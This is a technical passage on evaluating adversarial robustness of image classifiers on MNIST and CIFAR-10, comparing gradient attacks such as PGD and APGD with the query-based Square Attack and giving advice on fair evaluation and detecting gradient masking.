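| PGD, one run | 62.4% | 70.6% |
| PGD, up to 10,000 restarts | 4.1% | 5.0% |
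| SignHunter | 62.1% | 65.7% |
| Bandits | 33.3% | 37.3% |
| Square Attack, one run | 6.1% | 2.6% |

PGD succeeds on these networks with enough restarts, so their gradients provide some useful information. But 10,000 restarts of 200 steps need up to 2 million gradients per image, while Square Attack gets a similar result with at most 20,000 forward passes. Its large windows probably move the image past local maxima where PGD gets stuck.

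Comparing the first two rows also overstates the effect of restarts, because the single run there used small steps. The single run in the Auto-PGD section, which used larger steps, does about as well as Bandits.

Square Attack doesn't always match PGD with restarts. On the CIFAR-10 version of logit squeezing at ε = 16/255, it reduced accuracy to 7.2%, while PGD with 100 restarts reduced it to 1.7%.

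### A discontinuous defence

Xiao and colleagues proposed a defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which activations are kept, which makes the output jump. A gradient computed on one side of a jump gives no information about the other side. Croce and Hein tested the CIFAR-10 version, which has 79.28% clean accuracy, at ε = 0.031.

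| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| FAB-T | 79.28% |
| APGD-CE | 39.99% |
| APGD-DLR-T | 32.34% |
| Square Attack | 20.44% |
| All four together | 18.50% |

FAB-T searches for the smallest successful change by treating the decision boundary as locally flat, and it broke no images. The two APGD attacks did much better, so the gradient still carries some information. The four attacks together break 194 more images than Square Attack alone, so the APGD attacks succeed on some images where Square Attack fails. Xiao and colleagues had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%.

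This network is an exception among the 28 CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested under an ℓ∞ limit. APGD-DLR-T was stronger than Square Attack on the other 27. The largest gap was on a network by Chan and colleagues, where accuracy was 71.43% under Square Attack and 0.53% under APGD-DLR-T. A network that resists Square Attack may therefore be just as fragile as one that resists only gradient attacks.

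### How a service can limit queries

The operator of a service can make queries slower, less informative or easier to trace. These measures don't remove the adversarial examples, so an attacker who has the model's weights or a good substitute model can still find them.

Limiting queries mainly protects networks that are already fairly robust. On the undefended ResNet-50 in the previous section, half of the successful Square Attack runs needed 11 queries or fewer, so most attacks would still succeed under a limit of 100 queries per image. The same limit would seriously hinder Square Attack on a robust network, where it is still using large windows after 100 queries.

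If an operator hides the scores and returns only the label, Square Attack can't compute the margin it uses to decide which changes to keep, but label-only and transfer attacks still work. MetaMind's service returned only labels, and Papernot and colleagues still fooled it with most of their adversarial images.

Rounding the scores has a weaker effect of the same kind. Suppose a service rounds probabilities to two decimal places, and the unrounded probability of the correct digit is 0.9997. The attacker sees 1.00 for that digit and 0.00 for every other. A proposal that lowers the unrounded probability to 0.998 is an improvement, but Square Attack discards it because the rounded scores don't change. It accepts a proposal only if that proposal lowers the probability below 0.995 in one step. An attacker could respond by also accepting proposals that leave the score unchanged, which would let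 the search move among images with the same rounded scores.

Random outputs make it harder to tell good proposals from bad ones. Suppose a proposal lowers the true margin by 0.05, and each reading has noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the attacker takes one reading of each image, the better image looks worse about 43% of the time. Averaging 20 readings of each image reduces this to about 21% but takes 20 times as many queries. Noise can also make an accepted image look better than it is, and the attack may then reject real improvements because they don't beat that overly favorable reading.

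Croce and Hein used 20 forward passes per proposal when they ran Square Attack on randomised CIFAR-10 defences. To save time, they reduced the number of proposals to 1,000, which still takes 20,000 passes per image. One defence's accuracy fell from 82.39% on clean images to 78.61% under Square Attack and 48.81% under APGD-CE, which averaged 20 gradients per step. The smaller number of proposals may explain part of this gap, but randomness doesn't hinder the two attacks equally.

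An operator can also look for long series of similar images. Late in a 5,000-query run on MNIST, each Square Attack proposal differs from the current image in at most 9 of 784 pixels. A service that compares each new query with stored recent ones could detect the series and block the account. The comparison would have to cover all users, since the attacker could spread the queries over many accounts. It would also have to tolerate customers who innocently submit the same image several times.

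The same check could catch an attacker who is still building a substitute. In the method of Papernot and colleagues, each new image differs from an earlier one by at most 0.1 per pixel. Once the substitute is ready, the attacker can submit each adversarial image once, so there is no series to detect.

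## The four attacks measured on the same MNIST networks

### Undefended networks

At ε = 0.3, an ordinary MNIST network has almost no resistance to iterated gradient attacks. In *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) attacked an undefended convolutional network with 99.1% accuracy on clean images. Its accuracy fell to 4% under FGSM and to 0% under the basic iterative method, which they treat as another name for PGD. Two other iterated gradient attacks also reduced it to 0%.

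The FGSM figure is close to the 6.4% that Mądry and colleagues measured on their undefended network. The two tests differ slightly because Schott and colleagues looked for the smallest successful change to each image and counted the image as broken if that change was at most 0.3. A short step along the FGSM direction can succeed when a full step of 0.3 overshoots.

A limit of 0.3 is too large to separate the attacks on such a network. The median size of the smallest successful change was 0.10 for FGSM and 0.08 for the iterated attacks, so changes of about a third of the limit or less were enough for half of the images. The attacks differ mainly in computation, since FGSM computes one gradient and PGD computes up to 40 or 100 to succeed on the last few per cent of images.

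In *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Alter, Lapid and Sipper (2024) used a smaller limit of 32/255, or about 0.125. They ran FGSM, PGD, Square Attack and AutoAttack on conventional MNIST networks and on Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn a curve for each connection instead of a single weight. Large Kolmogorov–Arnold networks were markedly more robust than conventional ones, but small and medium ones were not consistently more robust.

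The settings Alter and colleagues used affect how well the attacks can be compared. PGD took 40 steps of 0.01, so it could move a pixel by at most 0.4. That is enough to cross even a mid-grey pixel's full interval at this limit (0.25), but not at ε = 0.3 (0.6). They ran the white-box attacks and AutoAttack on the whole test set, but Square Attack on only 1,000 random images. If accuracy is near 50%, this sample gives a standard error of about 1.6 points, so small differences between Square Attack and PGD could be sampling error. They used adversarial training only on CIFAR-10 and on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters in the MNIST format, so their work has no defended MNIST network to compare with the ones below.

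### Nine defended networks

Croce and Hein ran the same attacks on nine defended MNIST networks at ε = 0.3, using all 10,000 test images. Five of these networks have appeared in earlier sections: the Madry network, TRADES, and the networks of Wong, Atzmon and Taghanaki and their colleagues. The other four come from these defences:

- Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a network so that certificates would be easier to compute.
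- Gowal and colleagues had the same aim in a 2019 paper on interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of values each unit can take over all allowed images.
- Ding and colleagues trained their network to keep the decision boundary far from the training images.
- Jang and colleagues trained theirs against attacks that a second network learns to generate.

Each attack ran with its usual AutoAttack budget. The last column gives the robust accuracy that the defenders reported, in some cases for only part of the test set.

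| Network | Clean images | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR-T | Square Attack | AutoAttack | Defenders' claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | 98.38% | 95.32% | 94.88% | 93.97% | 93.96% | 96.38% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 98.34% | 94.79% | 93.93% | 92.88% | 92.83% | 93.88% |
| TRADES | 99.48% | 93.60% | 93.58% | 92.97% | 92.81% | 95.60% |
| Ding and colleagues | 98.95% | 94.58% | 94.62% | 91.42% | 91.40% | 92.59% |
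| Atzmon and colleagues | 99.35% | 99.10% | 94.16% | 90.86% | 90.85% | 97.35% |
| Madry network | 98.53% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 88.56% | 88.50% | 89.62% |
| Jang and colleagues | 98.47% | 94.05% | 93.56% | 88.00% | 87.99% | 94.61% |
| Wong and colleagues | 98.50% | 86.68% | 86.34% | 83.07% | 82.93% | 88.77% |
| Taghanaki and colleagues | 98.86% | 30.50% | 0.00% | under 0.1% | 0.00% | 64.25% |

Square Attack is the strongest single attack on the first eight networks, where its lead over the better of the two APGD attacks ranges from 0.61 points on TRADES to 5.56 points on the network of Jang et al. On the ninth, both Square Attack and APGD-DLR-T break practically every image. APGD-DLR-T beats APGD-CE on seven networks, but by large margins only on those of Atzmon et al. and Taghanaki et al., where the softmax probably saturates. FAB-T, the fourth attack in AutoAttack, is weaker than both versions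 of APGD on seven of the nine networks.

AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds, but it never improves on Square Attack alone by more than about 0.15 points, so the gradient attacks break hardly any images that Square Attack misses. On the Madry network, Square Attack breaks 997 images and APGD-DLR-T breaks 796. The other three attacks together break only 6 images that Square Attack misses, so Square Attack also breaks at least 790 of APGD-DLR-T's 796. It breaks at least 201 images that APGD-DLR-T misses.

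The choice of attack also changes which defence looks better. Jang and colleagues' network is 2.99 points more robust than the Madry network under APGD-DLR-T but 0.56 points less robust under Square Attack. Atzmon and colleagues' network has the highest claimed accuracy of the nine but only the fifth-highest under AutoAttack.

All nine claimed accuracies were too high, by 1.05 to 64.25 points. A single run of Square Attack brought each network's accuracy below the claimed figure. APGD-DLR-T did so for six networks, but on the other three (those of Gowal et al., Ding et al. and Mądry et al.) it left a higher accuracy than the defenders had reported.

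### The Madry network under all four attacks

The PGD results in the table below come from Mądry and colleagues. So does the FGSM result for the Madry network, because Croce and Hein did not run FGSM. The two APGD rows and the Square Attack row come from Croce and Hein's AutoAttack paper. The cost column gives the maximum number of passes an attack can use on one image, counting a backward pass the same as a forward pass.

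| Attack | Budget per image | Cost in forward passes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 step | 2 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 steps | 80 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 steps, 20 restarts | 4,000 | 89.3% |
| Untargeted APGD-DLR | 100 steps, 5 restarts | 1,000 | 89.75% |
| APGD-DLR-T | 100 steps, 9 targets | 1,800 | 90.57% |
| Square Attack | 5,000 queries | 5,000 | 88.56% |

FGSM makes the network misclassify about 320 images that it classifies correctly without an attack, roughly a third as many as Square Attack does. Using FGSM alone would overestimate the network's robust accuracy by at least 7 points.

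The rows do not rank the methods fairly because the budgets differ. PGD with 20 restarts leaves a lower accuracy than either version of APGD-DLR, but it can use up to four times the computation of the untargeted version and more than twice that of the targeted one.

The two papers may have tested different weights. Mądry and colleagues report 98.8% accuracy on clean images, and Croce and Hein report 98.53%, a difference of about 27 images. Mądry's team trained two copies of the network from different initial weights for its attack challenge, one public and one secret. A gap of a few tenths of a point between the papers could therefore come from the different weights rather than the attacks. This doesn't affect Square Attack's lead over APGD-DLR-T, because both figures come from the same test.

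Mądry and colleagues also tried two variations on their 40-step PGD attack, which left 93.2% accuracy with the cross-entropy loss. Using the CW loss instead left 94.0%, which fits the later finding that cross-entropy works well on this network. A targeted version left 92.7%, so targeting is not always a disadvantage on this network, although APGD-DLR-T does worse than the untargeted attack with five restarts.

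### Giving the gradient attacks more restarts

The nine-network table understates what gradient attacks can do on MNIST, because APGD-CE runs only once and APGD-DLR-T runs once per target. Croce and Hein also ran PGD and APGD with 100 steps and 5 restarts. The next table shows those results for eight of the networks and omits the one that breaks completely. The PGD column gives the best result from six versions with the cross-entropy loss. The last column shows how far Square Attack's single run is ahead of the best result in the same row.

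| Network | Best PGD version | APGD-CE | Untargeted APGD-DLR | Lead of Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | 94.98% | 94.58% | 94.77% | 0.61 points |
| Gowal and colleagues | 94.19% | 93.81% | 93.84% | 0.93 points |
| TRADES | 93.80% | 93.14% | 93.96% | 0.17 points |
| Ding and colleagues | 93.53% | 93.51% | 94.03% | 2.09 points |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 98.79% | 98.79% | 94.54% | 3.68 points |
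| Madry network | 90.29% | 89.40% | 89.75% | 0.84 points |
| Jang and colleagues | 92.47% | 92.45% | 92.15% | 4.15 points |
| Wong and colleagues | 86.30% | 84.74% | 85.39% | 1.67 points |

Square Attack still comes first on all eight networks, but its lead on TRADES is down to 17 images. Each gradient attack uses at most 1,000 forward passes, a fifth of Square Attack's limit. With equal computation, the order on TRADES could easily change. A change is less likely on the network of Jang and colleagues, because four extra runs of APGD-CE lowered its accuracy by only 1.60 points, leaving it 4.45 points higher than under Square Attack.

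How PGD compares with APGD-CE also depends on the network. APGD-CE finds adversarial examples for 156 more images than the best PGD version on the network of Wong and colleagues, but for only 2 more on the networks of Ding and colleagues and Jang and colleagues.

### The opposite order on CIFAR-10

In the same study, Croce and Hein also tested CIFAR-10 networks for six of these defences, at ε = 8/255 or 0.031, which are almost equal. In the last two columns, a positive number means that accuracy was higher under Square Attack than under APGD-DLR-T, so Square Attack was weaker.

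| Defence | APGD-DLR-T, CIFAR-10 | Square Attack, CIFAR-10 | Difference, CIFAR-10 | Difference, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 53.10% | 59.43% | +6.33 | −0.61 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.28% | 53.10% | +8.82 | −2.01 |
| Wong and colleagues | 43.22% | 53.32% | +10.10 | −3.27 |
| Ding and colleagues | 41.74% | 55.53% | +13.79 | −3.20 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 41.16% | 47.99% | +6.83 | −3.30 |
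| Jang and colleagues | 34.96% | 44.33% | +9.37 | −5.56 |

On CIFAR-10, the order of the attacks reverses for every defence. AutoAttack lowers the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network to 44.04%, breaking only 24 more images than APGD-DLR-T does alone. APGD-DLR-T therefore breaks nearly every image that the full set of attacks breaks, as Square Attack does on MNIST.

The training method alone can't explain Square Attack's success on MNIST, because the same methods give the opposite result on CIFAR-10. The images, the limit and the architecture all differ between the two columns, so the table does not show which of them matters.

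One possible factor is the number of values the attack has to search. An MNIST image has 784, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, and a standard ImageNet input has about 150,000. As that number grows, random search should become less effective relative to an attack with a useful gradient. On the only ImageNet network in the study tested under an ℓ∞ limit, Square Attack left 46.8% accuracy and APGD-DLR-T left 27.7%. This gap of 19.1 points is wider than any in the table. The result is consistent with this explanation, but a single network is weak evidence, and the datasets differ in many other ways.

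### What a larger budget buys

Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack on the Madry network with 50 restarts of 20,000 queries each, which reduced the network's accuracy to 88.25%. The best white-box attack known at the time had reduced it to 88.13%, and SignHunter had reduced it to 91.47%.

The longer run had a budget of up to a million queries for each surviving image, or about 8.8 billion forward passes for the 8,825 survivors. The standard run of 5,000 queries per image left 88.56% of images unbroken, so a budget 200 times larger broke only about 31 more.

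The same settings lowered the accuracy of TRADES from 92.97% to 92.58%, a difference of 39 images. The best earlier result on that network was 93.33%, from a white-box attack, and even the standard run with 5,000 queries brought accuracy below that.

Extra queries can help Square Attack much more on other networks. Against the discontinuous CIFAR-10 defence of Xiao and colleagues, Croce and Hein doubled the query limit to 10,000 and added restarts, for ten runs in total. Accuracy fell from 20.44% to 8.0%, although they measured the second figure on only 500 images. The Madry network's accuracy fell only slightly under a far greater increase in queries, which suggests that running Square Attack longer would break few more images.

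The public MNIST challenge supports the same conclusion. Its final best entry, at 88.00%, is only 25 images below the 50-restart result, and the longest PGD attack by Gowal and colleagues falls between the two. Such close agreement between very different searches makes a much lower true value less likely but does not rule one out.

### Why MNIST may favour random search

None of these studies included an experiment to isolate the cause of Square Attack's success on MNIST, but some measurements of the images and networks are relevant.

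MNIST pixels are nearly binary, as Schott and colleagues point out. A network can exploit this by rounding every pixel below 0.5 to 0 and every other pixel to 1 before it classifies the image. At ε = 0.3, black pixels stay below 0.5 and white pixels stay above it, so rounding undoes every change to them. Only pixels that start between 0.2 and 0.8 can flip, and most of these lie along the edges of strokes.

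Schott and colleagues trained a network with this rounding step and no adversarial training, and compared it with the Madry network. They attacked both with a wide range of methods and, for each image, kept the smallest change that caused a misclassification.

| Network | Clean images | Accuracy at ε = 0.3 | Median smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99.1% | 0% | 0.08 |
| With rounding | 98.5% | 64% | 0.34 |
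| Madry network | 98.8% | 88% | 0.34 |

Schott and colleagues conclude that the Madry network performs "not much better than simple input binarization". The medians support this, since the median change needed to fool the network is the same for the Madry network and the one that rounds its inputs. At ε = 0.3, however, the Madry network is 24 points more accurate. Its accuracy drops from 88% to 50% between 0.30 and 0.34, just past the limit used in its training. Another rounding network in the same study, which models each digit class separately, kept only 77% accuracy at 0.3 but had a median of 0.44. Schott and colleagues note that this network would have been well ahead at a limit of 0.35. Rounding thus accounts for much of what adversarial training achieves on MNIST, but not for all of the 88% accuracy at 0.3.

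The Madry network learned something similar to rounding by itself in the threshold filters of its first layer. Madry and colleagues observe that changing a pixel by up to ε has no effect on such a filter if the pixel is more than ε below the filter's threshold.

They also found that the second layer's weights are sparse and vary over a wider range than in an ordinary network. The constants added to each class score in the output layer are far from equal and follow a similar pattern in both trained copies. They suggest this is because some digits are especially easy to attack, so the network learns to predict them less readily.

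PGD can still miss a useful change to a grey pixel because of a threshold. A pixel with an original value of 0.2 can move within [0, 0.5]. If its current value is 0.3 and a filter's threshold is 0.4, the pixel gets no gradient through that filter, but a positive Square Attack window sets it to 0.5 and activates the filter.

More results from Schott and colleagues fit this account. They ran gradient attacks with both exact gradients and gradients estimated from differences between scores, trying several step sizes for the estimate. The table gives accuracy at ε = 0.3. The momentum method is PGD with a running average of gradients, and DeepFool repeatedly moves the image towards the nearest decision boundary.

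| Attack | Undefended, exact | Undefended, estimated | Madry network, exact | Madry network, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 4% | 21% | 93% | 89% |
| PGD | 0% | 37% | 90% | 89% |
| Momentum method | 0% | 36% | 90% | 89% |
| DeepFool | 0% | 0% | 90% | 90% |

On the undefended network, estimated gradients work no better than exact ones, and sometimes worse. On the Madry network, they make FGSM 4 points stronger and two other attacks 1 point stronger. This may be because a difference taken over a long enough distance crosses a threshold. But the estimated versions were also tried with several distances, and the extra tries alone might explain a gain of 1 point.

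Using these measurements to explain Square Attack's lead is still conjecture, with at least two gaps in the argument. First, many of the zero gradients are accurate under the ℓ∞ limit, as the previous section explained, and do not hinder PGD. Second, the thresholds can explain the lead only through pixels that can cross them, and neither Mądry and colleagues nor Andriushchenko and colleagues counted those pixels.

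This explanation is also based on only one network. Square Attack's lead is largest on Jang and colleagues' network, but nobody in these studies inspected that network's first layer. One direct test would be to count the threshold filters in all nine networks and check whether Square Attack's lead grows with the number of filters. Another would be to replace the Madry network's filters with smooth approximations during the attack and check whether PGD then matches Square Attack.

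A second explanation is that Square Attack has a narrower search because it keeps every pixel at one end of its allowed interval, where successful ℓ∞ perturbations usually lie. But the same restriction applies on CIFAR-10, where Square Attack is the weaker method, so it can't explain the reversal unless something specific to MNIST also contributes.

### How many images remain undecided

Every accuracy so far is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. For one of the nine networks, that of Zhang, Chen and colleagues, Croce and Hein also cite a proof that at least 93.32% of the test images are safe at ε = 0.3. AutoAttack leaves this network with an accuracy of 93.96%, which is therefore at most 0.64 percentage points above its true robust accuracy.

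In terms of the 10,000 test images, the results are:

| Result | Images |
|---|---|
| misclassified without an attack | 162 |
| correct at first, but AutoAttack finds an adversarial example | 442 |
| undecided | 64 |
| certified as safe | 9,332 |

Between 442 and 506 of the images that the network initially classifies correctly therefore have an adversarial example. One can use this range to work out how many of them each attack misses.

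| Attack | Images broken | Vulnerable images missed | Share of vulnerable images found |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE, one run | 306 | 136 to 200 | 60% to 69% |
| APGD-DLR-T | 350 | 92 to 156 | 69% to 79% |
| Square Attack | 441 | 1 to 65 | 87% to nearly 100% |

Robust accuracy understates these differences. Most images are safe on this network, so an attack can miss many of the vulnerable ones and still come close to the correct accuracy. APGD-CE's 95.32%, for example, is at most 2 points too high, yet that run missed at least 3 in 10 of the images it could have broken.

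The certificate does not cover the other eight networks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained their network to make proofs about it easy, which may also have made it easier to attack thoroughly. On that network, Square Attack is only 0.61 points ahead of five runs of APGD-CE, compared with 4.45 points on the network of Jang and colleagues. These studies give no comparable lower bound for the Madry network, so the 88.00% from the public challenge is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

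## How to run and read a fair comparison

Croce and Hein's MNIST results are easy to compare because every attack faced the same weights and the same 10,000 images. Anyone with a trained digit classifier can run a similar test:

1. Fix one set of weights and switch the network to evaluation mode. In training mode, dropout turns units off at random, and batch normalisation makes an image's scores depend on the other images in the batch.
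2. Run the network on the unchanged test images and record which ones it gets right. Use the same images for every attack.
3. Scale the pixels to [0, 1] and set ε = 0.3 on that scale.
4. Write down each attack's budget, loss, step size, number of restarts and random seed.
5. Run each attack on every image that the network got right.
6. Save the adversarial images as floating-point numbers.
7. Use separate code to check that each saved image gets a wrong label, that no pixel moved by more than 0.3, and that every pixel is still in [0, 1].

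The last step needs a tolerance of about 0.000001 for rounding errors. Saving images as ordinary 8-bit files causes much larger errors. A change of 0.3 is 76.5 grey levels, which is rounded to 76 or 77 when the image is saved. At 77 levels the change is 0.302, which exceeds the 0.3 limit.

The attack code should also save any adversarial image it finds during a run. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) found that PGD in four popular libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned only the last image. On the discontinuous network of Xiao and colleagues, for 23% of the images tested, PGD found an adversarial example but returned a later image that the network classified correctly.

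### The normalisation error

Many MNIST programs subtract the average pixel value, 0.1307, and divide by the standard deviation, 0.3081, before the image enters the network. If the attack works on these normalised values with ε = 0.3, the real limit in pixel units is

0.3 × 0.3081 ≈ 0.092

which is less than a third of the intended one. This error can make an undefended network look fairly robust. For the undefended network that Schott and colleagues tested, 0.092 is close to the median size of the smallest successful change, so roughly half of the images would survive the attack.

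Clipping on the wrong scale causes the opposite error. After normalisation, a black pixel has the value −0.42 and a white one 2.82. Code that clips these values to [0, 1] turns white into 1, which is 0.44 in pixel units. This moves the pixel by 0.56, almost twice the limit, so the attack looks stronger than it is.

The simplest solution is to make normalisation the first layer of the network, so that the attack only handles pixels between 0 and 1. Both errors show up in the saved images. If the largest pixel change across the test set is 0.092, the limit was too small, and if it is 0.56, the clipping was wrong.

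### Budgets and software

An attack given more computation can look stronger even if its method is no better. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, a benchmark that gives every gradient attack the same budget and counts both forward and backward passes. With a budget of 2,000 passes per image, PGD and APGD-DLR could each make ten runs of 100 steps and Square Attack could make 2,000 queries, while FGSM would use only two passes.

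Results at several budgets are more informative than results at one. An evaluator can read PGD's accuracy after 50 steps from a 100-step run, but APGD needs a separate run for each budget because its checkpoints depend on the total number of steps. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommend trying at least ten random starting points and doubling the number of iterations. If doubling the iterations produces more adversarial examples, the original budget was too small.

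The choice of software can matter more than the choice of attack. AttackBench scores an attack by how closely the model's accuracy under it, measured across a range of ε, matches the lowest accuracy that all the tested attacks achieve together. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in the AdvLib library and 26% in the ART library. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the loss function. They did not test MNIST, but a gap this large is reason enough to name the library and its version in any comparison.

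### Combining attacks image by image

Two attacks that reduce a network to the same accuracy may cause it to misclassify different images. In this invented example, a network classifies ten images correctly before the attacks, and a cross marks each image it misclassifies under an attack.

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
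| Attack A | | × | | | × | | × | | | | 70% |
| Attack B | | | | | × | | | × | × | | 70% |
| Either attack | | × | | | × | | × | × | × | | 50% |

Each attack breaks three of the ten images, leaving 70% accuracy, and together they break five. An attacker with access to both can use whichever works on a given image, so the network's robust accuracy on these images is at most 50%. With the same two averages, the combined accuracy could have been as low as 40%, if the attacks had broken no image in common, or as high as 70%, if they had broken the same three. An evaluator therefore can't calculate the combined accuracy from the averages and needs the result for each image.

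When one network looks better under PGD and another looks better under Square Attack, Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the networks' accuracies under the combined attacks.

### Sampling error and paired comparisons

The test images are a sample of all the digits that people might write. If robust accuracy is p and the sample has n images, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

At 90% accuracy, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points for 10,000 images, 0.95 points for 1,000 and 3 points for 100. Pintor and colleagues used 100 images per network, which is enough to show accuracy falling from 95% to 1%, but not to distinguish two attacks whose results differ by one point. The standard error also leaves out the variation between networks trained by the same method from different initial weights.

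When two attacks run on the same images, their sampling errors largely cancel. For example, a sample with many ambiguous digits lowers accuracy under both attacks. The difference in accuracy depends only on the images where one attack succeeds and the other fails.

Suppose attack A leaves 90% accuracy on 1,000 images and attack B leaves 89%. If we treat the results as independent, the difference has a standard error of 1.4 points, so a 1-point gap looks like chance. But suppose the saved results show that B breaks 12 images that A misses, while A breaks only 2 that B misses. McNemar's test uses only these 14 images. If the attacks were equally strong, each image would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would happen about 1.3% of the time. If the split were 50 to 40, the gap would be the same, but a split at least that uneven would happen about 34%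 of the time.

Pairing changes how to read the published results for TRADES. Square Attack left 92.97% accuracy and APGD-DLR-T left 93.58%, a difference of 61 images. If the two results are treated as independent, the gap of 0.61 points has a standard error of 0.35, which is weak evidence that Square Attack is better. Croce and Hein don't list results for each image, but the accuracy of 92.81% under all four attacks combined shows that the other three break only 16 images that Square Attack misses. Square Attack and APGD-DLR-T therefore have different outcomes on at most 93 images, and the paired standard error is at most 0.10 points. The gap is about six times that, so the choice of test images is very unlikely to explain it.

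Pairing doesn't remove the randomness of the attacks, so PGD and Square Attack should each be run with several random seeds before anyone gives much weight to a difference of ten or twenty images.

### Signs that an attack has failed

If a network keeps high accuracy under an attack, either it is robust or the attack isn't working. Athalye and colleagues listed signs of gradient masking, and Carlini and colleagues turned them into routine tests.

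The first check is to raise ε and plot the accuracy. The curve should never rise, and with no limit on the change it should reach 0%. At ε = 0.5 on MNIST, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The network gives that grey image a single label, so it can be robust only on images of that digit. The most common digit in the test set, 1, makes up about 11% of the images. If PGD or APGD leaves accuracy above that share at ε = 0.5, it has missed adversarial examples. FGSM can fail this test just because its single step overshoots.

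An attack with many steps should also beat an attack with one. If FGSM beats PGD, the PGD steps may be too small to reach the perturbation limit, or the loss may be too rough to follow. Plotting the loss after each step can help show which is the cause. Carlini and colleagues warn against using FGSM as the only attack, but it is a useful reference for this check. *Evasion Attacks* (2026), a small comparison designed for students, includes both FGSM and PGD to strengthen its evaluation.

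Pintor and colleagues measure six kinds of failure directly during the attack:

| Failure | How to detect it | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| No gradient | the gradient is zero or can't be computed | use a smooth approximation of the faulty part |
| Unstable loss | the loss differs by 10% or more on average at 100 random points very close to the image | average many gradients |
| Discarded success | an earlier image fooled the network but the last one doesn't | keep the best image |
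| Unfinished search | at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss came in the last 10 steps | use more or larger steps |
| Wrong model | the image fools a simplified copy but not the full defence | attack the full defence |
| Stuck search | the attack fails even with no limit on the change | change the loss |

These tests can show how an attack needs to be fixed. One defence, a group of networks trained to disagree, had 48% accuracy after 10 steps of PGD, and the test for an unfinished search was positive on every image. After 100 steps, accuracy fell to 0%. On a network trained with defensive distillation, accuracy was 99% under APGD with cross-entropy, because the gradient was missing, and 0% under APGD-DLR.

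The test for a stuck search is harder to interpret. It was positive for all six recent robust models that Pintor and colleagues examined, and they call those evaluations unreliable. But an attack that gets stuck far from the original image may still work well within a small limit, so a positive result doesn't show how much the reported accuracy would fall.

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) records the gradient's length at each PGD step and the cosine similarity between consecutive gradients. A length near zero suggests saturation, and a low similarity suggests that the loss is too rough for the attack to follow.

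### When Square Attack beats the gradient attacks

A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the best white-box attack should be at least as strong. If a gradient-free attack does better, Carlini and colleagues consider that strong evidence of gradient masking. They add that there should be very few images on which only the gradient-free attack succeeds. According to Pintor and colleagues, RobustBench similarly flags an evaluation as potentially flawed if Square Attack reduces accuracy more than the gradient attacks do.

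On MNIST, this rule would flag eight of the nine networks in Croce and Hein's table. One of them, from Zhang, Chen and colleagues, has a certificate showing that nearly all of its apparent robustness is real. Square Attack's lead shows that the gradient attacks missed some images, which can happen even on a truly robust network.

The size of the gap between attacks is more informative. On the Madry network, Square Attack's huge lead over PGD under an ℓ2 limit showed that the PGD results were almost worthless. Under the ℓ∞ limit, its lead is only about 2 points, and PGD with a very large budget closes it.

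Carlini and colleagues advise looking at the images on which only the black-box attack succeeds. For the Madry network there are about 200 of these, few enough to run the gradient attack on each one with hundreds of restarts. If the restarts succeed, the original search was too short or got stuck. If they all fail, the next step is to examine the gradients near the adversarial images that Square Attack found.

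A network may also lack this sign without being robust. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes networks with strong gradient masking that Square Attack could partly overcome. When several of these networks were combined into a simple random ensemble, Square Attack failed. Comparing only the gradient attacks with Square Attack could therefore make such an ensemble look robust.

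### Why a fixed set of attacks is only a minimum

AutoAttack uses the same settings on every network, which makes results from different papers comparable but means that its attacks aren't adjusted to the network under test. Croce and Hein don't claim that AutoAttack is the strongest possible attack. In September 2021 its developers added automatic checks for networks on which the standard version may be unsuitable or insufficient, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms.

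A new defence can accidentally break an assumption behind one of the attacks. Pintor and colleagues tested a classifier with an extra class for rejected inputs. Its class scores are nearly equal for images unlike the training data, which makes the denominator of the DLR loss extremely small. The classifier kept 20% accuracy under APGD-DLR and 2% under APGD with cross-entropy.

An adaptive attack is designed for a specific defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used adaptive attacks to defeat thirteen published defences, although most of the papers proposing those defences had already tried such attacks. No single strategy worked on all thirteen. For each defence, they read the paper and its code, guessed which part was stopping ordinary attacks, and designed a loss around that part.

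One of the thirteen defenses was an MNIST classifier that Li and colleagues built from generative models. For each digit, it draws ten random codes for the image, computes four terms from each code and combines them into a logit. A separate detector rejects inputs with unusual class probabilities. In the original paper, standard attacks left its accuracy above 0% even at ε = 0.5, where an attacker can erase the digit.

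Tramèr and colleagues attacked a classifier with random output at ε = 0.3. More PGD steps didn't help, but random changes with a few thousand tries per image brought accuracy below 50%, because the classifier mislabels even an unchanged image 5 to 10% of the time. At 10%, submitting the same clean image 20 times would produce at least one error with probability 88%. An evaluator must therefore test each saved image repeatedly when the classifier is randomized, and can't count a single wrong label as a success.

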